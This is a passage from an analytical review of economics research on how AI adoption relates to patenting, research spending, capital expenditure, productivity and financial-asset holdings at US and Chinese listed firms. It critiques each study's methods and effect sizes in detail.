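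| Outcome | Main estimate | With reweighted comparison firms |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patents | 19% | 14% (significant only at the 10% level) |
| Citations per patent, relative to similar patents | 39% | 17% |
| Originality | 22% | 12% |
| Generality | 57% | 27% |
| Share of exploitative patents | 17% | 9% |
| Share of exploratory patents | 21% (significant only at the 10% level) | 20% (not significant) |

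Most of the effects shrink by about half when the firms being compared are more alike, so the smaller figures are safer to rely on. Patents still increase by 24% when Acharya and colleagues leave out all patents on AI technology, and by 15% among firms outside the technology sector.

It may seem odd that patents became both more exploitative and more original, but the two measures capture different things. A patent is exploitative if at least 80% of its citations go to work that the firm already knows, meaning patents that it filed or cited in the previous five years. Originality depends on how widely the citations spread across fields of technology:

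$$\text{Originality} = 1 - \sum_k B_k^2$$

where $B_k$ is the share of citations that go to field $k$. Suppose a maker of cameras has worked with optics, batteries and software for years. It files a patent with ten citations, four to optics, three to batteries and three to software, and it has used nine of the ten sources before. The patent is exploitative, because 90% of its sources are familiar. Its originality is 1 − (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09) = 0.66, which is high. If the firm instead entered chemistry and cited only unfamiliar chemical patents, the result would be exploratory and have an originality of zero. Generality uses the same formula for the later patents that cite the invention, so it measures how widely other inventors use it.

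Acharya and colleagues conclude that AI shifts firms toward exploitative innovation, but the evidence for a shift is weak. The exploratory share of patents rose by at least as much as the exploitative share, though the exploratory estimate is far less certain. Both shares can rise together because a patent with half its citations to familiar work counts as neither.

When a firm files no patents in a year, Acharya and colleagues enter zero for every measure, including originality. A firm that goes from filing patents in three years out of five to filing every year will therefore show a large rise in average originality, even if each patent is as original as before. After three years, the exploitative share, claims per patent and inventors per patent had each risen by 17%, although they measure very different things, as one would expect if adopters simply had fewer years without patents. Citations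 and generality rose by much more, so they are better evidence that the patents themselves changed.

The timing supports a link with AI. Adopters and comparison firms followed similar paths before adoption, and the gap in patent numbers became significant two years after it. Other checks provide weaker support. When Acharya and colleagues use firms' ties to universities strong in AI as an instrument, the coefficient for patents is 6.118, which taken literally means that adoption multiplies a firm's patents by about 450. This version has no firm fixed effects, because the ties date from 2010 and do not change, so it compares different firms and is not a useful guide to the size of the effect.

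In another check, Acharya and colleagues randomly assign false adoption dates to firms that never adopted AI. These dates should have no effect, but they are associated with a significant 19% fall in patents. Acharya and colleagues find this reassuring because the estimate is not positive. One possible reason for the fall is that the real adopters, whose patenting was rising, remained in the comparison group. Whatever the cause, the failed check is poor support for the main estimate.

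### Research spending rises and capital expenditure does not

The spending result comes closest to a shift. Acharya and colleagues divide research spending and capital expenditure by total assets to account for firm size. They run the stacked comparison on each ratio, this time with ordinary linear regression. The t-statistics in brackets are the estimates divided by their standard errors, and values above about 2 or below about -2 are significant at the 5% level.

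| Years after adoption | Research spending / total assets | Capital expenditure / total assets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 (3.19) | −0.000 (−0.12) |
| 2 | 0.006 (3.09) | −0.001 (−0.71) |
| 3 | 0.006 (2.92) | −0.001 (−0.58) |

A coefficient of 0.006 is 0.6% of assets, or $6 million a year for a firm with assets of $1 billion. Adopters spent an average of 4.7% of their assets on research over the whole period, so the increase is roughly an eighth of that average. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 1.0% of assets.

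Given this result, the adopters seem to have moved toward research relative to equipment, which could not be established from the AI worker data. General growth cannot explain the result, because it would leave both ratios unchanged. A fall in the adopters' assets alone cannot explain it either, because that would have raised both. Acharya and colleagues also find no significant change in the number of employees or the stock of physical capital.

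The result could also reflect changes at the comparison firms. More than a fifth of the firms that never adopted AI are drug companies, many of which have large research budgets and little equipment. When a young drug company sells new shares, the cash adds to its assets, so its ratio of research spending to assets falls even if it spends as much on research as before. If this happened often after 2016, the adopters' ratio would rise relative to the comparison group without any change at the adopters. The regression cannot rule this out because it does not limit comparisons to firms in the same industry. The version with the university instrument does compare firms within industries, but its estimate of 13.7 percentage points is almost three times the average adopter's research ratio.

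The drug companies may also help explain why adopters held less cash, an average of 18% of assets compared with 27% at the other firms. In the AI worker data, firms with more cash in 2010 went on to invest more in AI. The averages do not adjust for industry, so they neither contradict that result nor show how adoption affected cash. Acharya and colleagues do not estimate the effect of adoption on cash or on stakes in other companies. The extra research money could have come from financial assets, higher profits, or lower dividends.

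They also take the lack of a significant change in operating costs as evidence that firms do not use AI mainly to save money. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large saving. One year after adoption, the confidence interval for the change in operating costs runs from a fall of about 29% of sales to a rise of about 56%.

### Two estimates of the gain in productivity

Acharya and colleagues find that total factor productivity rises at the adopting firms, and from this they calculate the effect on the whole US economy. They put it at 1.51% in one version of the paper and 0.61% in another. The 1.51% version is undated but very probably earlier, because they also give 0.61% in slides dated March 2026. The 0.61% version also extends a check on non-adopters that the other leaves in a footnote, which suggests the same order.

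The later calculation is

$$\Delta \ln A \approx w_S\,\beta + (w_S + w_N)\,\beta_N$$

where $w_S$ and $w_N$ are the shares of GDP that adopters and non-adopters in the sample produce, $\beta$ is the adopters' gain relative to the others, and $\beta_N$ is the change at non-adopters. The version with 1.51%, in which Acharya and colleagues assume no change at non-adopters, uses only the first term.

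| Input | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters' share of GDP | 27% | 8.72% |
| Adopters' gain relative to non-adopters (log points) | 0.056 | 0.085 |
| Change at non-adopters (log points) | none | −0.007 |
| Gain for the economy | 1.51% | 0.61% |

The estimate falls from 1.51% to 0.61% entirely because of the change in adopters' share of GDP. The new share alone would lower it to 0.49%. The larger gain at adopters raises this to 0.74%, and the losses at other firms lower it to 0.61%. Both versions use the 2015 value added of the same 518 adopters, so Acharya and colleagues must have changed how they measure value added.

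The estimate for the firms themselves also depends on the method. In the earlier version, the gain falls from 0.065 after one year to 0.047 after three. In the later version, which first removes yearly changes common to an industry, it rises from 0.082 to 0.093. Because the estimates differ this much between drafts, the result is less certain than its statistical significance suggests.

The 0.61% is closer to a single rise in the level of productivity than to extra growth every year, because most of the firms' gain appears within one year of adoption and changes little afterwards. This makes it hard to compare with forecasts of AI's effect on annual growth. A rise of this size could easily go unnoticed in national statistics. *Firm Growth from the Artificial Intelligence Boom* (2026), which covers 30 years of AI patents, finds that firms with such patents grow faster than other innovators,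 but that no effect is visible yet in the economy as a whole.

Both drafts report the same pattern in spending.

### AI in company descriptions and in patents

US listed companies must describe their business at the start of the annual report they file with the securities regulator. *Unpacking the AI Transformation*, a paper from Nanyang Technological University, uses large language models to find statements about AI in these descriptions from 2010 to 2022. It sorts the statements into three kinds: awareness of AI, use in products, and use in the firm's own processes. It then relates the change in this text-based measure over seven years to changes in the firm's accounts.

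Firms whose AI measure rose by one standard deviation more had 5.7% higher capital expenditure, 3% higher operating expenses and 4.6% higher market value. Statements about processes were associated with rising sales, and statements about products with higher value in the long run. The study reports capital expenditure as a percentage increase, not relative to firm size, and has no separate result for research spending, most of which is part of operating expenses. If the increases in capital expenditure and operating expenses both refer to dollar amounts, these firms' spending on equipment rose relative to their running costs, but the results don't show whether they shifted toward or away from research.

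A third way to detect AI is to look for patents outside information technology (IT) that cite AI patents, as Morse and Nain (2026) do in *AI-Absorbing Innovation*. One example is a microsurgery device that builds on earlier inventions in facial recognition. They find about 300,000 such patents among the 6.7 million that the US patent office granted outside IT between 1979 and 2024. In the last two years, about one in ten of US firms' non-IT patents cited AI.

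Morse and Nain estimate a separate regression for each of the five years after a firm files such patents. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI-absorbing innovation is associated with about 0.23% more employment per year. Output, profits and the stock of capital also grow faster, while productivity does not change. Because firms choose what to invent, Morse and Nain also use the number of AI patents from universities and federal laboratories in the same local labour market as an instrument, and the employment effect remains.

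New processes contribute to output and profits only in the third to fifth year. Morse and Nain say the firms needed the extra capital for their higher revenue. By this account the firms grew, and there is no sign that they changed how they divided their money.

### Why the results on capital expenditure disagree

| Study | Sign of AI adoption | Measure of investment | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
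| Acharya and colleagues | First AI product installed | Capital expenditure / total assets | 1 to 3 years | No significant change |
| Acharya and colleagues | First AI product installed | Stock of physical capital | 1 to 3 years | No significant change |
| Nanyang | Statements about AI in annual reports | Capital expenditure | 7 years | 5.7% higher per standard deviation |
| Morse and Nain | Patents outside IT that cite AI patents | Stock of capital | Up to 5 years | Faster growth |

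Part of the disagreement comes from scaling, because studies can correctly report different results for the same growing firm. If a firm has assets of 100, physical capital of 40 and capital expenditure of 5, and everything grows by a fifth, capital rises to 48 and capital expenditure to 6. A study that measures either one in dollars will report a 20% increase. A study that measures capital expenditure as a share of assets will report no change, because the share stays at 5%.

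Scaling cannot be the whole explanation, because Acharya and colleagues also find no significant rise in the unscaled stock of physical capital. That estimate is imprecise, however. Its confidence interval after three years runs from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 6%, so moderate growth is possible. The estimates for capital expenditure also differ less than they appear to. For a firm that spends 4% of its assets on equipment and buildings, a 5.7% rise in that spending equals only 0.23 percentage points of assets, which is near the upper end of what the ratio results allow.

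The length of time each study covers probably matters as well. A company can install a software library in an afternoon, but it may take years to develop a product with it and build a factory to make it. Acharya and colleagues follow spending for three years, which may be long enough to see a larger research budget but too short to see new plants. The seven-year changes in the Nanyang study would include both.

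The three signs of AI adoption also identify different firms. Installing an AI product requires little commitment. A firm that includes AI in the official description of its business has probably gone further, and may sell AI products that need their own equipment. A firm in Morse and Nain's data has invented something physical, such as a surgical device, and has to manufacture it. Morse and Nain find a correlation of only 0.09 between their measure and AI hiring, so the term "AI adopters" can refer to largely different groups of firms, even among US listed companies.

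Finally, many firms rent what they need. Waddell and Weitz, of the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, report that a survey of US executives found little growth in capital per worker, because most adopters rent intangible capital from other companies. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) presents the research based on this survey. Several of the products that Acharya and colleagues track are rented cloud services, and others are free. A firm normally records the fee for a cloud service as a running cost, while the servers appear in the accounts of the company that owns them. An adopter can therefore spend money on computing while its capital expenditure stays flat.

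Renting AI does not seem to be the norm everywhere. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) find that AI raises output per worker by 4% at European firms, and they attribute the gain to more capital per worker. They also stress that firms need to invest in software, data and training to get the full benefit. Some of the difference between the European and American results may come from accounting, since one study can count software and data as capital while another counts them as running costs.

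## Chinese listed firms: AI use and innovation

Studies of AI at Chinese companies usually detect it in annual reports. They cover A-share firms, meaning mainland Chinese companies listed in Shanghai or Shenzhen, and they share a basic design. The researchers take a list of AI terms, count how often the terms appear in a firm's report each year, and relate the count to the firm's patents:

$$\ln(1+P_{it}) = \beta\,\ln(1+W_{it}) + \gamma X_{it} + \alpha_i + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

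Here $P_{it}$ is the number of patents that firm $i$ applies for in year $t$, and $W_{it}$ is the number of AI words in its report. The remaining terms are the controls, the firm and year effects, and the unexplained part. Adding one keeps firms with no patents or no AI words in the data, because zero has no logarithm. The logarithm gives the first few mentions the most weight. Going from no AI words to one raises the score by 0.69, while going from 50 to 51 raises it by 0.02. This weighting makes sense if the first mentions mark when a firm starts to use AI, which depends on whether the words reflect real use.

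Rech, Musa and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting financial distress in dynamic environments*, found almost no trace of AI in Chinese firms' reports and patents from 2009 to 2014, and found it in only about half of the firms in 2020 and 2021. The Chinese government published a national AI plan in 2017, and provinces offered subsidies. Year effects remove only the part of this push that reached all firms equally, not local subsidies that may have led some firms both to write about AI and to file more patents.

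### Patents in familiar and in new fields

Liu and Li (2025), in *How Does Applying Artificial Intelligence Influence Firms’ Ambidextrous Innovation Performance?*, apply this design to 3,139 firms from 2014 to 2023, excluding finance and software companies. Like Acharya and colleagues, they separate exploratory from exploitative patents, but they use the technology class on the application instead of citations. A patent is exploitative if the firm has applied for another in the same class during the previous five years, and exploratory otherwise. A carmaker's first battery patent would be exploratory, and another the following year would be exploitative.

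The coefficient on the AI score is 0.075 for exploitative patents and 0.033 for exploratory ones, with standard errors of 0.015 and 0.013. The average score corresponds to about one AI word in the section of a firm's report where managers discuss the business, and a score one standard deviation higher corresponds to four or five. That increase is associated with about 7.5% more exploitative patents and 3.2% more exploratory ones (strictly, patents plus one). For a typical firm in the sample, which files about 14 exploitative and three exploratory patents a year, this is roughly one more exploitative patent a year and one more exploratory patent every seven years.

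Lasting differences between firms account for most of the raw link between AI use and patenting. Without controls or fixed effects, the coefficient for exploitative patents is 0.513. Adding firm and year effects reduces it to 0.116, and adding the controls reduces it to 0.075. Estimates from any study without firm effects are therefore likely to include a good deal that has nothing to do with AI, such as some companies having always patented more.

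The main estimates control for research spending as a share of total assets. They compare years in which a firm spent a similar share of its assets on research, so they cannot show whether AI led it to spend more. Liu and Li don't report an estimate of how AI affects research spending.

Several of their other results are less reliable than the main one. When Liu and Li match firms with high AI scores to similar firms with low scores, the coefficients become 0.028 for exploitative patents and 0.069 for exploratory patents, which reverses their order in the main results. Either the ranking is fragile or the table contains an error, but Liu and Li do not comment on the reversal. Estimates using an instrument based on the number of post offices in a firm's city in 1984 are about 28 times the main ones, so they can't be used to judge the size of the effect.

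The link is also weakest among firms that hold AI patents, where one might expect AI use to be most genuine. Their coefficients are 0.034 and −0.041, and neither is significant. Liu and Li conclude that AI helps most when a firm is starting from nothing. But firms with AI patents provide only 2,042 of the 20,998 observations, and their confidence interval for exploitative patents just reaches the overall estimate of 0.075.

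### Patents that combine technologies in new ways

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking AI's Radical Innovation Potential*, study 22,291 observations from a longer period, 2007 to 2023. They call a patent radical if it combines technology classes in a way that did not appear in the previous five years. They leave out AI patents so that a firm cannot raise both its AI score and its innovation score by inventing AI. The median firm files one radical patent a year, so "radical" has a much weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech.

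The coefficient is 0.060 (standard error 0.008). An AI score one standard deviation higher is associated with about 8% more radical patents, or one extra radical patent every five or six years at a typical firm. In a separate check, firms with higher AI scores also had more patents among the 1% most cited by other inventors. This check is useful because a patent can combine classes in a new way and still be worthless.

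However, Wang and colleagues include industry and year effects but no firm effects, so their estimate compares companies that write more about AI with others in the same industry that write less. They also relate patents to AI scores from one, two and three years earlier and find coefficients of 0.059, 0.059 and 0.050, which they interpret as a lasting effect of AI. Lasting differences between firms would also produce similar coefficients across the three years. A generally inventive company will have more patents than its rivals every year, whichever year's AI score the researcher uses.

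The coefficient is larger for firms that adopted AI later or more slowly. It is 0.069 for firms that adopted AI in 2017 or later and 0.024 for earlier adopters. For the slowest adopters it is 0.105, compared with 0.036 for the fastest. Wang and colleagues suggest that late adopters could buy more mature tools and that slow adopters had time to fit AI into their work. The differences may also partly reflect the logarithm, which gives the most weight to a firm's first mentions of AI, because late and slow adopters tend to use few AI words.

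### More innovation and weaker finances

*The Impact of AI Use on Organizational Financial and Innovation Performance* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses annual-report text to study A-share firms from 2017 to 2024. In its preliminary results, AI use is associated with better innovation performance and worse financial performance.

Accounting rules alone could produce this combination, because research spending and the running costs of AI reduce this year's profit, while any income from the resulting products comes later. Other evidence from China suggests that AI has been expensive in its early years. Rech and colleagues cite a study of Chinese listed firms in which AI had no link with gross operating efficiency and a negative link with net efficiency. They relate such results to the "productivity J-curve", the idea that a firm first pays for data, training and reorganisation and only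 later becomes more productive.

If this is right, the poor financial results should eventually reverse. Until then, the firm has less of its own money to spend and may have to cut other parts of its budget.

### The case that AI crowds out other innovation

A firm that adopts AI has to pay for hardware, software and specialists, and then for ongoing maintenance and upgrades. If it cannot raise more money, it has to cut other spending, and research is easy to cut because doing so does little harm that year. AI projects also tend to show results sooner than research does, so managers whose performance the board judges every year have a reason to prefer them, even when research would be worth more to the firm in the long run. Once the firm has reorganised its work around AI, it may also stop looking for other kinds of solutions.

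Lei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Innovation Paradox of AI-Driven Development*, make this case and test it on 10,827 observations of A-share firms from 2013 to 2023. They find that an AI score one standard deviation higher is associated with 4.94% fewer invention patents, the type that Chinese law reserves for new technical solutions. For a typical firm, with about five such patents a year, that is one fewer every three years.

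Lei and colleagues then look at where the resources might have come from. The same difference in the AI score is associated with a 1.5 percentage point lower share of research staff, compared with an average of 13.2%. Fixed assets such as buildings and machines are 1.3 percentage points lower as a share of total assets, compared with an average of 22.4%. Because these are shares, they come closer than patent counts to measuring a shift in resources. Lei and colleagues estimate that the lower share of research staff accounts for about a quarter of the fall in patents, and the lower share of fixed assets for about a fifth.

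The differences between firms also fit the argument. The coefficient is −0.235 for firms that can raise money easily and −0.377 for those that cannot, as one would expect if AI and research compete for a fixed budget. It is closer to zero at firms whose managers own more of the shares and so have more to lose from neglecting the long term.

If Lei and colleagues' estimates are right, crowding out affects patent quality at least as much as quantity. They conclude that firms protect their best projects because the coefficients for patent quality are smaller than those for patent numbers, but this comparison is misleading because the outcomes have different units. Their coefficient for highly cited patents is −0.156, so one standard deviation more AI goes with a fall of about three percentage points in the share of a firm's patents that are highly cited. By definition, about a quarter of all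 patents are highly cited, so this is a fall of about 12%, which is proportionally larger than the fall in patent numbers.

The study's weakness is that Lei and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, include no firm effects, so they compare different companies with one another. A low share of research staff may be a lasting feature of firms that write a lot about AI, rather than an effect of AI.

The estimates also have problems. Lei and colleagues describe a Poisson regression, a method for counts, but their outcome is already a logarithm. If they estimated the formula as they wrote it, the fall in patents would be about 9% instead of 5%. The coefficient for the current year's AI score is −0.246 in the main regression and stays exactly the same when they add the scores of the three previous years. This is hard to explain if they estimated all four coefficients together, because the sample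 is 30% smaller and a firm's scores in neighbouring years are probably similar.

| Study | Type of patent | Firm effects | Change per standard deviation of AI score | At a typical firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Li | Exploitative | Yes | +7.5% | One more a year |
| Liu and Li | Exploratory | Yes | +3.2% | One more every seven years |
| Wang and colleagues | Radical | No | +8% | One more every five or six years |
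| Lei and colleagues | All invention patents | No | −5% | One fewer every three years |

The opposite signs in the last two rows are puzzling because both studies use the same list of AI terms, which includes cloud computing and the Internet of Things. Part of the reason may be that Lei and colleagues divide the number of AI words by the length of the report. If inventive firms write longer reports, a simple count gives them higher AI scores, and dividing by length removes this advantage. But Wang and colleagues control for research spending and leave out AI patents. Both choices should make their estimate lower than that of Lei and colleagues, yet it is higher.

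Liu and Li's estimates deserve the most weight because they come from comparing each firm with itself over time. The estimates are positive, so crowding out does not appear to be the usual outcome, though it may still happen at firms that are short of money.

### More patents from each yuan of research

The main reply to the crowding-out argument is that AI makes research more productive, so a firm can spend less and still invent more. Xue's *Artificial Intelligence Adoption, Innovation Efficiency, and Governance Mechanisms* supports this, finding that AI adoption significantly improved innovation efficiency at A-share firms from 2012 to 2023. The gain is larger at firms with more institutional shareholders, executives with a digital background, or more media attention. All three may pressure managers to use AI well instead of just announcing it.

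Liu and Li find the same when they divide a firm's patent applications by its research spending. They estimate that about half of the link between AI and exploitative patents runs through this ratio, and most of the link between AI and exploratory ones. This calculation is close to circular. Patents are the ratio's numerator, so the ratio will "explain" the number of patents whether or not AI has anything to do with it.

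Efficiency can also rise despite crowding out, or even because of it. Suppose a firm spends 100 million yuan on research and files 20 patents, or 0.20 per million yuan. It then moves 30 million yuan from research to AI. The firm drops its least promising projects first, so patents fall only to 16, and the ratio rises to 0.23. Research spending has fallen by 30% and patents by 20%, but efficiency has risen by 14%, so a study that measured only efficiency would make AI look like a success.

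The reply therefore needs evidence that the total number of patents rises even when research spending is free to change. Liu and Li's main estimate does not provide it, because the regression holds research spending constant as a share of assets, and crowding out would work by reducing that spending. Their simpler estimate, with firm and year effects but no controls, lets research spending change. It is larger than the main one, at 0.116 for exploitative and 0.058 for exploratory patents. On average, then, firms file more patents in years when they write more about AI, even after any loss to the research budget. However, these figures include the effect of growth.

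The evidence on staff also conflicts with the crowding-out argument. Liu and Li find that a one-standard-deviation higher AI score is associated with an increase of about 0.4 percentage points in the share of employees with a master's degree or higher, and Babina and colleagues found a similar shift toward educated workers in the United States. A firm could hire more graduates and still have a smaller share of research staff, for example if the graduates run AI systems. The rise in graduates explains almost none of the increase in patents. Adding it to the regression lowers the coefficient for exploitative patents only from 0.075 to 0.073.

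Research spending would be better evidence on crowding out than patents or staff numbers. Acharya and colleagues found that US firms spent more on research relative to their assets after installing AI, which is the opposite of crowding out. The Chinese text-based studies mostly use research spending as a control variable, but researchers studying the country's AI pilot zones have examined it more directly.

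### Longer horizons or only more patents

None of these studies shows that AI makes firms invest for the longer term, which would mean committing more of their money to projects that pay off late. A patent application does not show how long the research took, what it cost or when the firm expects to earn anything from it.

The mix of patents is indirect evidence, since exploratory work usually takes longer and fails more often. At Liu and Li's typical firm, a one-standard-deviation rise in the AI score would lower the exploratory share of patents slightly, from 18.8% to 18.2%. AI has no link with exploratory patents in highly competitive industries, while the coefficient is 0.056 in less competitive ones. Liu and Li reason that firms under pressure use AI for quick gains. They say the same of firms with few spare resources, but the estimates do not support this, because the coefficient for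 exploratory patents is larger at those firms (0.034) than at firms with plenty of resources (0.026).

*Artificial intelligence and firm technological diversification*, by contrast, uses a difference-in-differences comparison of listed manufacturers from 2013 to 2022 and finds that AI widens the range of technologies in which firms work, particularly into fields unrelated to their existing ones. This effect is weaker at firms with a large stock of knowledge. Moving into a distant field suggests more ambition than refining an old product, but it may not take long if the firm can buy the knowledge or hire people who have it.

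Large amounts of data may keep firms that use AI closer to what they already know. Liu and Li find that AI has a stronger link with exploitative patents and a weaker one with exploratory patents at firms whose reports mention data more. They argue that AI learns from existing records and so favours options on which the firm already has many records. Wang and colleagues find something similar for digital technology in general. Their AI coefficient is about 0.10 at a firm with an average digital score and 0.06 at a firm one standard deviation above it. In both studies, however, the word list for AI overlaps with the list for data or digital technology. Liu and Li count "algorithm" as both AI and data, and Wang and colleagues count "cloud computing" as both AI and digital technology. The tests therefore do not cleanly separate AI from the data and digital technology that firms use with it.

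The results of Yang and colleagues are the most suggestive, because a firm that invests for the long term would accept lower profits now in return for more innovation. But the same results would appear if AI cost more than managers expected while patenting rose for other reasons. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to know whether the firms chose to spend more on research and whether their profits later recovered. Rech and colleagues also cite work by Lin and Sun (2026) that links AI at Chinese firms to the ability to balance short-term returns with long-term growth, but a better balance could come from higher current returns as easily as from more long-term investment.

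Subsidies are another reason to be cautious about treating patents as long-term investment. Rech and colleagues note that Chinese subsidies have been significantly higher for invention patents than for other types, which encourages firms to file them. In Wang and colleagues' data, the link between AI and radical patents is also stronger at firms with more innovation subsidies. The coefficient rises from 0.048 with no subsidy to 0.074 at a firm whose subsidies are one standard deviation above the average. They suggest that public money lets firms take bigger risks with AI. But a firm that files a patent mainly to get a subsidy is not investing for the long term, even if the patent is in a new field.

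## Chinese listed firms: digital technology and more financial assets

In a September 2025 working paper, Guo and colleagues conclude that firms hold more financial assets, both short-term and long-term, as they become more digital. They use about 27,900 annual observations of A-share firms from 2010 to 2022.

### An index of digital words

Guo and colleagues search each annual report for about 130 terms in five groups and add up how often the terms appear.

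| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Digital technology | Big data, cloud computing, blockchain, machine learning, facial recognition |
| Information systems | Information management, information software, networking |
| Intelligent management | Automation, numerical control, intelligent warehousing, integration |
| Digital marketing | E-commerce, mobile payment, internet strategy |
| Digital efficiency | Smart grid, intelligent customer service, fintech, quantitative finance |

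Guo and colleagues describe the total as a measure of "the extent of AI adoption", but only about a dozen of the terms name AI techniques or familiar uses of them. Every occurrence counts the same, so everyday words such as "automation", "integration" and "internet" probably dominate the total. A factory with computer-controlled lathes and an online shop could score highly without using any machine learning. They give no separate results for the AI terms, so their findings concern digital technology in general, and AI's part in them is unknown.

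Several of the terms are about finance, including "internet finance", "digital finance", "open banking" and "quantitative finance". This could create a link with financial assets that is unrelated to how a firm uses technology. Suppose a furniture maker buys a stake in an online lender and describes the new "internet finance" business in its annual report. Its digital score and its long-term financial assets both rise that year, although it makes and sells furniture as before. In their rules for choosing the sample, Guo and colleagues also do not mention excluding banks, brokers or insurers, which would use these terms often and hold many financial assets.

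The scale of the index is also unclear. Guo and colleagues say they take the logarithm of the number of digital words, but the index averages 0.0122 and its maximum is 0.4554. No whole-number count has a logarithm of 0.4554, because the logarithm of one is 0 and the logarithm of two is 0.69. They may have divided the count by the length of the report. Without the formula, readers cannot convert a change in the index into a number of words, so the standard deviation (0.024) is the best available unit for judging the size of a change.

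A firm one standard deviation above the average has about three times the average score. The highest score is 18 standard deviations above the average, so a few extreme reports could strongly affect the results. Guo and colleagues removed 20 observations that had too much influence on the digital coefficient. They suspect measurement errors but don't report the result with those observations included.

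### What counts as a financial asset

The outcomes are two ratios, each divided by the firm's total assets.

| Ratio | Contents | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term financial assets | Cash and bank deposits; financial assets that the firm values at market prices through its profit and loss account, such as securities held for trading | 19.6% |
| Long-term financial assets | Long-term equity investments; available-for-sale assets; bonds held to maturity; investment property; interest receivable; dividends receivable | 5.6% |

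Available-for-sale assets are shares and bonds that a firm neither trades actively nor has committed itself to keeping.

The short-term ratio includes the money a firm needs to pay wages and suppliers. Cash probably makes up most of it, though Guo and colleagues do not report the split. A higher ratio may therefore mean that the firm is keeping a larger reserve rather than moving into financial investment. Guo and colleagues find that the ratio rises with digital technology, whereas it should fall if, as they argue in their review of earlier research, the technology reduces uncertainty and so weakens the motive for holding cash. The rise fits better with the collateral argument, under which firms that depend on intangible assets should hold more cash.

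The long-term ratio is a closer measure of strategic financial holdings, but it too combines different kinds of assets. It even includes dividends that the firm will receive next month. Guo and colleagues do not estimate the components separately, so an increase could come from stakes in suppliers or from a company renting out an old factory after automating production elsewhere.

### How large the basic estimates are

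The first regression relates each ratio to the digital index and to controls such as size, debt and profitability. The coefficient is 0.6104 for short-term assets and 0.1364 for long-term assets. Guo and colleagues read these as increases of 0.61 and 0.14 percentage points for a one-unit rise in the index. But they record the ratios as fractions, so 0.6104 means 61 percentage points. A one-unit rise is also more than twice the highest score in the sample, so no firm comes near it. One standard deviation gives more realistic sizes:

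$$0.6104 \times 0.024 \approx 0.0146, \qquad 0.1364 \times 0.024 \approx 0.0033$$

A firm with a digital score one standard deviation higher holds about 1.5 percentage points more of its total assets as short-term financial assets and 0.33 points more as long-term financial assets. For a company with total assets of 1 billion yuan, that is about 15 million yuan more in short-term financial assets and 3.3 million more in long-term ones.

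Guo and colleagues' results don't show that digital firms particularly favour short-term assets. They stress that the short-term coefficient is 4.5 times the long-term one, but the average firm also holds 3.5 times as much in short-term assets as in long-term assets. Relative to these averages, the increases are 7.5% for short-term assets and 5.9% for long-term assets, and the 95% confidence intervals (about 7% to 8% and 4% to 8%) overlap.

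This regression probably compares firms with one another. Guo and colleagues write its formula with firm and year effects, but the results look as if they left out the firm effects. The regression explains 17% of the variation in short-term assets and 9% of the variation in long-term assets. Their later regressions, labelled as including both effects, explain 64% and 75%.

The coefficients on firm size also change sign between the two sets of results. Larger firms hold less in short-term assets in the first set and more in the second, and the reverse is true for long-term assets. Guo and colleagues suggest that digital technology has changed the role of size. A simpler explanation is that the second set compares each firm with itself over time. If the first set lacks firm effects, its coefficients include lasting differences between companies, such as the large amounts of cash that young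 technology firms still have from selling shares.

### Before and after digital transformation

The difference-in-differences results are more informative because they are based on changes within firms. Guo and colleagues match each firm with a medium or high digital score (the treated firms) with up to three low-scoring firms of similar size, debt, profitability and age.

The paper does not explain how the starting year of a firm's digital transformation was chosen. It cannot be the first year a firm uses a digital word, because every report in the sample has a score above zero. The paper also refers at one point to a digital transformation "policy", but does not name one.

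The table gives the estimates in percentage points of total assets, with standard errors in brackets.

| Regression | Short-term assets | Long-term assets |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 0.55 (0.22) | 1.89 (0.12) |
| Allowing low-scoring firms a separate trend | 0.85 (0.35) | 1.73 (0.18) |
| With an instrument based on optical cables | 2.14 (0.73) | 1.71 (0.38) |
| Repeated alongside the tests of mechanisms | 0.5 (0.2) | 1.9 (0.1) |

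In their main comparison, Guo and colleagues find a stronger effect on long-term assets than on short-term assets, although they say the opposite in their abstract. Long-term assets rise by more than three times as much in percentage points, and the gap is about four times its standard error even on the least favourable assumption about how the errors in the two estimates are related. Relative to their averages, long-term assets rise by about 34% and short-term assets by about 3%. The long-term estimate is also larger in all six groups when they divide the firms by region, ownership and size.

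Only the instrumental-variable estimate is larger for short-term assets than for long-term assets, and it is too imprecise to establish which increased more. The confidence interval for short-term assets runs from about 0.7 to 3.6 points, which includes the long-term estimate of 1.71. Relative to the averages, the long-term increase is again much larger, at 31% compared with 11% for short-term assets.

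The instrument multiplies the density of long-distance optical cables in a firm's province by an indicator for the years after transformation. The rationale is that good cables make digital technology cheaper, and the government decides where to lay them. But if the indicator switches on in the year each firm starts its transformation, the instrument depends on the firm's own choice, which it is meant to exclude. It would then predict digital transformation extremely well simply because both variables are zero until that year. That would fit the reported F-statistic of 1,391, compared with the conventional minimum of 10.

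Guo and colleagues also assign digital transformation to firms at random 3,000 times. The false estimates centre on zero, and the real ones are far larger. The result is therefore unlikely to be chance, but the test cannot show whether firms go digital when they were going to buy financial assets anyway. It probably also exaggerates how precise the results are, because the false estimates vary only about half as much as the standard errors of the real ones imply.

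The long-term estimates for the six groups raise another doubt because they range from 2.6 to 3.3 points, all well above the 1.89 points for the whole sample. When researchers split a sample in two, they would normally expect one estimate above the overall figure and one below it. The regressions for the groups may therefore differ from the main one in some way that Guo and colleagues do not mention. The direction of the long-term result is consistent, but its size is less certain than the small standard error suggests.

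Guo and colleagues cite Siemens, the German engineering company, as an example. They report that its short-term financial assets rose from 4.8% to 7.1% between 2015 and 2020, and its long-term financial assets from 11.4% to 18.9%. They say this matches their estimates, but the increases (2.3 and 7.5 percentage points) are about four times as large as estimated. They also don't compare Siemens with another firm, so the figures don't show how much of the change came from digital technology.

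Taken at face value, the main comparison is evidence of financialisation. Short-term and long-term financial assets together rise by 2.44 percentage points as a share of total assets, so the share of everything else, such as factories, inventory and unpaid customer bills, falls by the same amount. This does not show that firms moved money away from innovation, because Guo and colleagues do not estimate any effect on research spending.

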